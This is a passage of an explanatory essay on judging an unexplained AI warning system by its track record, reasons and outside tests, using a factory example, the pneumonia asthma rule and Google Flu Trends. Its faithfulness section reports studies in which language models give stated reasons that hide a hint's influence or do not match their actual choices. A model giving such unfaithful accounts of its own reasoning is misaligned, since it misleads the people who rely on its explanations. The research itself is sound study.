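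Consent is a harder issue. Tsai and colleagues obtained it from the doctors but not from the patients. They argued that the risk was minimal, that the trial didn't single out a particular group of hospital patients, that everyone received standard care, and that the AI results were fully disclosed when doctors made decisions. The last point can't have applied to the control group while its alerts were hidden. The claim of minimal risk is also weaker if the alert predicts death. In the factory, the people standing next to the machines are the ones in danger, so the manager should ask them as well as the foreman before withholding any warnings.

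Testers can also limit how long they withhold warnings by using a bet like the earlier one against luck. They chose which warnings to withhold by coin flip, so if stopping machines makes no difference, each failure is equally likely to follow a withheld warning or a shown one. If stopping prevents 80 percent of failures, five in six of those that still occur will follow withheld warnings. A gambler who bets on that 80 percent effect multiplies their money by 1.67 after each failure that follows a withheld warning and by 0.33 after each that follows a shown one. Six failures in a row after withheld warnings would turn 1 unit into 21, enough to end the trial at the usual threshold of 20. That could happen after about 40 warnings, and the manager could then show the foreman the other 60.

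Once everyone sees every warning, the success rate is again a poor measure of foresight. The manager can still compare machines that just missed a warning with machines that just received one. If the system sends a warning whenever its internal score reaches 80, machines that score 79 should be much like those that score 81, except that the foreman stops only the second group. The review that describes Verma's study also covers one by Gallo and colleagues, who used such a threshold and estimated that alerts reduced the need to step up patients' care. This method doesn't require withholding any warnings, but it applies only to cases near the threshold, and machines that score 99 may be quite different. If the vendor later releases a new version, the manager can run it silently beside the old one while still acting on the old one's warnings.

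## Does it matter that the system gives no reasons?

A text message that gave no reason helped doctors in Taiwan save lives. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who receives such a message is entitled to believe it. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking, and people can trust their eyes without knowing how eyes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman as the turning point for this view. Goldman later defended track records as evidence about experts.

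Durán and Jongsma applied the idea to AI in 2021. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes their argument that researchers may believe an AI system's results if its algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one understands how. Doctors already rely on many medicines without knowing how they work. Joel Dudley, who helped build an AI system that predicts diseases from hospital records, says in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes". Dudley worried less about the system's opacity than about whether clinical trials could show it to be safe.

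### Norman the clairvoyant

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the example of Norman, an imaginary clairvoyant. Norman's hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. Under simple reliabilism, this belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought it was irrational. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows, he has no way to tell where the president is, and he should ignore the hunch.

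*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes Goldman's reply that Norman does have evidence, and that it counts against him. A real clairvoyant would keep having strange hunches that turned out to be right, and Norman has noticed no such pattern. Beddor compares him with a clairvoyant baby, who has had no chance to check anything. Beddor is inclined to think the baby's beliefs are justified.

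The dispute matters much less once Norman starts keeping a log. If he writes down 100 hunches, checks them against the news and finds them all correct, he has a good reason to trust the next one, even though he doesn't know where it comes from. If his employer keeps the log instead, the employer has that reason even if Norman doesn't. The factory manager is in the employer's position, so BonJour's example is a better argument for keeping records than for demanding reasons.

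A log is less useful when other evidence contradicts a warning. BonJour's Samantha, described in Florida International University's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's*, believes the president is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere. The manager would face the same problem if the AI system warned about machine 7 an hour after an engineer had inspected it and found nothing wrong. The manager could defer to whichever is more reliable, the engineer or the system, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that reliabilism can't yet settle such conflicts between doctors and AI systems. The manager would need to know how often warnings came true for machines that had just passed an inspection, and last year's 20 warnings may include no such case.

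Philosophers call a broader version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. In an example that Beddor adapts, someone looks out of the window on a sunny Tuesday and sees a maple tree. The process that produced the belief could be described as vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday, and each may have a different success rate. The next factory warning can likewise be grouped with all the system's warnings, with those from version 2.3 or with those about old machines in winter. If the system gave reasons, the manager would have a better idea of which past warnings to compare this one with.

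Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that reliability means a tendency to be right, and that a track record is only part of the evidence for it. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics. Durán contrasts this with a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its AUROC was 0.95. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. This test doesn't show that the difference was related to crime, or that it would appear in photographs from another source.

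Durán thinks nobody would be justified in calling someone a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network was. Part of the objection may be about fairness. Butts describes a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners riot and nobody can tell which one didn't. Many philosophers think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone. But a machine can't be treated unfairly, so the manager can stop machine 7 on statistical evidence that a court should perhaps reject.

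### A reason to check before Friday

Suppose each of next year's 20 warnings gives an overheating bearing as its reason, and a mechanic who checks straight away finds an overheating bearing in 12 of the 20 machines. If random checks find overheating bearings in a tenth of machines, 20 such checks would find two on average, and would find 12 or more less than once in 10 million tries. The manager would know within a year that the system can detect overheating bearings, but confirming that its warnings beat the minor-fault rule would take nearly eight years.

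A good reason also raises the prior. The six hits raised a prior of 1 in 10 only to 16 percent when the system was compared with a guesser who picks machines with recent faults, but they would raise a prior of 1 in 2 to 64 percent. The prior matters less as the record grows, so reasons help most when the record is short or the harm is rare.

Jason Matheny, who joined the US intelligence research agency IARPA in 2009, told Scientific American that analysts were keen to have an AI model that forecast events such as weapons tests, as long as they could explain it to a decision maker. They may have wanted explanations because, if the model predicted a North Korean attack on Alaska, nobody could wait for 20 similar warnings to see how many came true.

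### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Their neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

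Their worry came from a less accurate program that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that was keeping their death rate low.

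The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because there might be similar rules that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care. They chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing a single number.

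A longer track record would not have exposed the rule. Next year's asthma patients would also have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so the networks' predictions for them would have looked accurate. A silent trial would not have exposed it either, since it leaves treatment unchanged. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

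The factory could make the same mistake. If a machine has a weak brake but a mechanic checks it every morning, the machine will rarely fail, and the AI system may learn to rate it as safe. A manager who then cancels the checks because the system has sent no warnings could cause an accident.

A readable model isn't always less accurate. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build and test a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each of 46 inputs and from ten pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. The new model had also learned the asthma rule. In addition, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, two suspicious patterns that the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had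 received earlier or more aggressive care.

### When Google's flu estimates stopped working

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. It estimated current illness, not future harm, but it shows how a system with a good record can start to fail. To build it, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by accident or because they also peaked in winter. They removed searches about high school basketball for this reason, but other winter terms were probably harder to spot.

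In 2009 swine flu spread outside the usual flu season, and Google Flu Trends missed it. Google revised the program that year, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figures. The most likely cause was a pair of changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people had flu.

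Google never published the list of 45 search terms that the program counted. Someone who knew the terms could have predicted that the program would fail in an outbreak outside winter, because it relied partly on winter searches. They could also have seen that changes to the search page might distort the searches it counted. Outsiders could not have detected either problem from the program's past accuracy.

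Comparing the estimates with official figures would have revealed the later failure fairly quickly. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, ten in a row would be too high about once in 1,000 tries. The real chance was greater, because each week's error tended to resemble the previous week's. The searches also remained useful. The program's average error was 0.49 percentage points and a simple projection from older official figures had an average error of 0.31, but combining the two reduced it to 0.23. A factory can't correct a system so quickly if the harm happens once in ten years, because the first sign of trouble may be an accident.

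### Reasons that mislead

A system that gives reasons may not give the real ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a *faithful* explanation, which accurately reflects how a model reached its answer, from a *plausible* one, which people find convincing. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, and these sometimes give conflicting results.

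Some researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning shows that the model used it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 AI models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

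By a keyword count, about 87 percent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment of the hint, but only 29 percent of the final answers did. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognized, though a short answer will always leave things out. A manager who receives the message "Do not run machine 7, its bearing is hot" sees only the final answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because three methods of judging the same responses gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

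Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's medical details, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in at most two details, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of errors that the explanation removed:

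score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained real information. These explanations were also more useful than those written by other, stronger models.

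But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

More capable models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are much better at identifying changes to a text that would reverse their own judgement. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and faithfulness among the leading companies' models. Newer models have since replaced many of those they tested.

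People can also find a reason convincing when the answer is wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who first chose the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 48 percent of the time. Those who first chose correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer 34 percent of the time.

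*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends making people stop and ask why the AI might be wrong before they accept its advice. The manager could also have a mechanic rate how convincing each reason is before anyone knows the outcome. If warnings with convincing reasons come true no more often than the others, the foreman should ignore the reasons and judge the warnings by their success rate.

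### Testing the system from outside

The manager can learn a lot about an unexplained system by experimenting with it. The first two tests in the table require the vendor to rerun or retrain the software, while the others need only its warnings and the factory's records.

| Test | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change one input at a time | A particular simple rule, such as following recent faults | Luck |
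| Remove a suspected shortcut | Leakage or an easy clue by that route | Luck, and shortcuts nobody suspected |
| Try a new site | Luck, selection of the best record, and quirks of the first factory | Shortcuts that both sites share |
| Check each subgroup | A rule based on that grouping, such as the age of the machine | Patterns within the groups |

None of these tests corrects loose scoring, which requires a matching rule fixed in advance.

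*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the first test with a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. The tester adds the word "secretly" and checks whether the model's judgement of Jordan changes. At the factory, the vendor could erase the record of recent minor faults, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the 20 warnings. If 16 warnings disappear, the system was relying heavily on that record. If all 20 remain, the system may still have detected those minor faults another way, for example from a gap in the vibration data when the machine jammed. Erasing an input can create a situation that never occurs in a real factory, so the manager should also compare real machine-weeks that differ in only one or two details, as Mayne and colleagues did with patients.

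This test could have exposed the asthma rule. The researchers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and seen whether the predicted risk fell. Testing every input this way would take 46 tests, and testing every pair would take another 1,035. But Caruana and colleagues also studied a hospital readmission model with 3,956 inputs, which make 7.8 million pairs. A doctor would also have to recognize which results made no medical sense.

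The vendor can retrain the system without a suspected shortcut and run a new trial. If the manager thinks the system has only learned that machine 7 is unreliable, the vendor can leave out the machines' numbers and ages. This may not be enough, because the system could recognize machine 7 by its usual vibration. The pneumonia data had the same problem, since wheezing was also an input and could have partly stood in for asthma. If the hits disappear after the change, the system probably depended on what the vendor removed, which could have been either a shortcut or useful information.

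Testing a system at a new site can remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Butts describes a tuberculosis system that used the type of X-ray machine as a clue, which would be useless in a hospital that scanned everyone with the same machine. Suppose the factory's system sends 20 warnings at a second factory, also with a 5 percent base rate, and gets one hit. A system with a 30 percent success rate would get one hit or none less than 1 percent of the time, so whatever produced the first factory's six hits probably doesn't work at the second. It might still work at the first if the second has different machines. Good results at a new site can also mislead. The asthma rule would probably have held in any hospital that gave asthma patients the same intensive care.

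The existing log is enough to check subgroups. For example, the three oldest machines might have had nearly half of last year's failures and received most of the warnings.

| | Machine-weeks | Failures | Warnings | Hits | Hits expected by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three oldest machines | 150 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Other 17 machines | 850 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 6 | 2.4 |

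Picking 20 machines at random, but with the same split between old and new as the system's warnings, would give six or more hits about 1 time in 40, compared with 1 in 3,000 if age were ignored. The system still did better than age alone would explain, but nearly all the evidence comes from three machines. It got one hit in six warnings on the others, so the manager can't tell whether it works there.

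The manager should choose the groups before looking at the results, because even a guesser will probably do well in one group if there are enough groups. A subgroup check can also miss a dangerous rule. The asthma rule would have passed, because the pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often.
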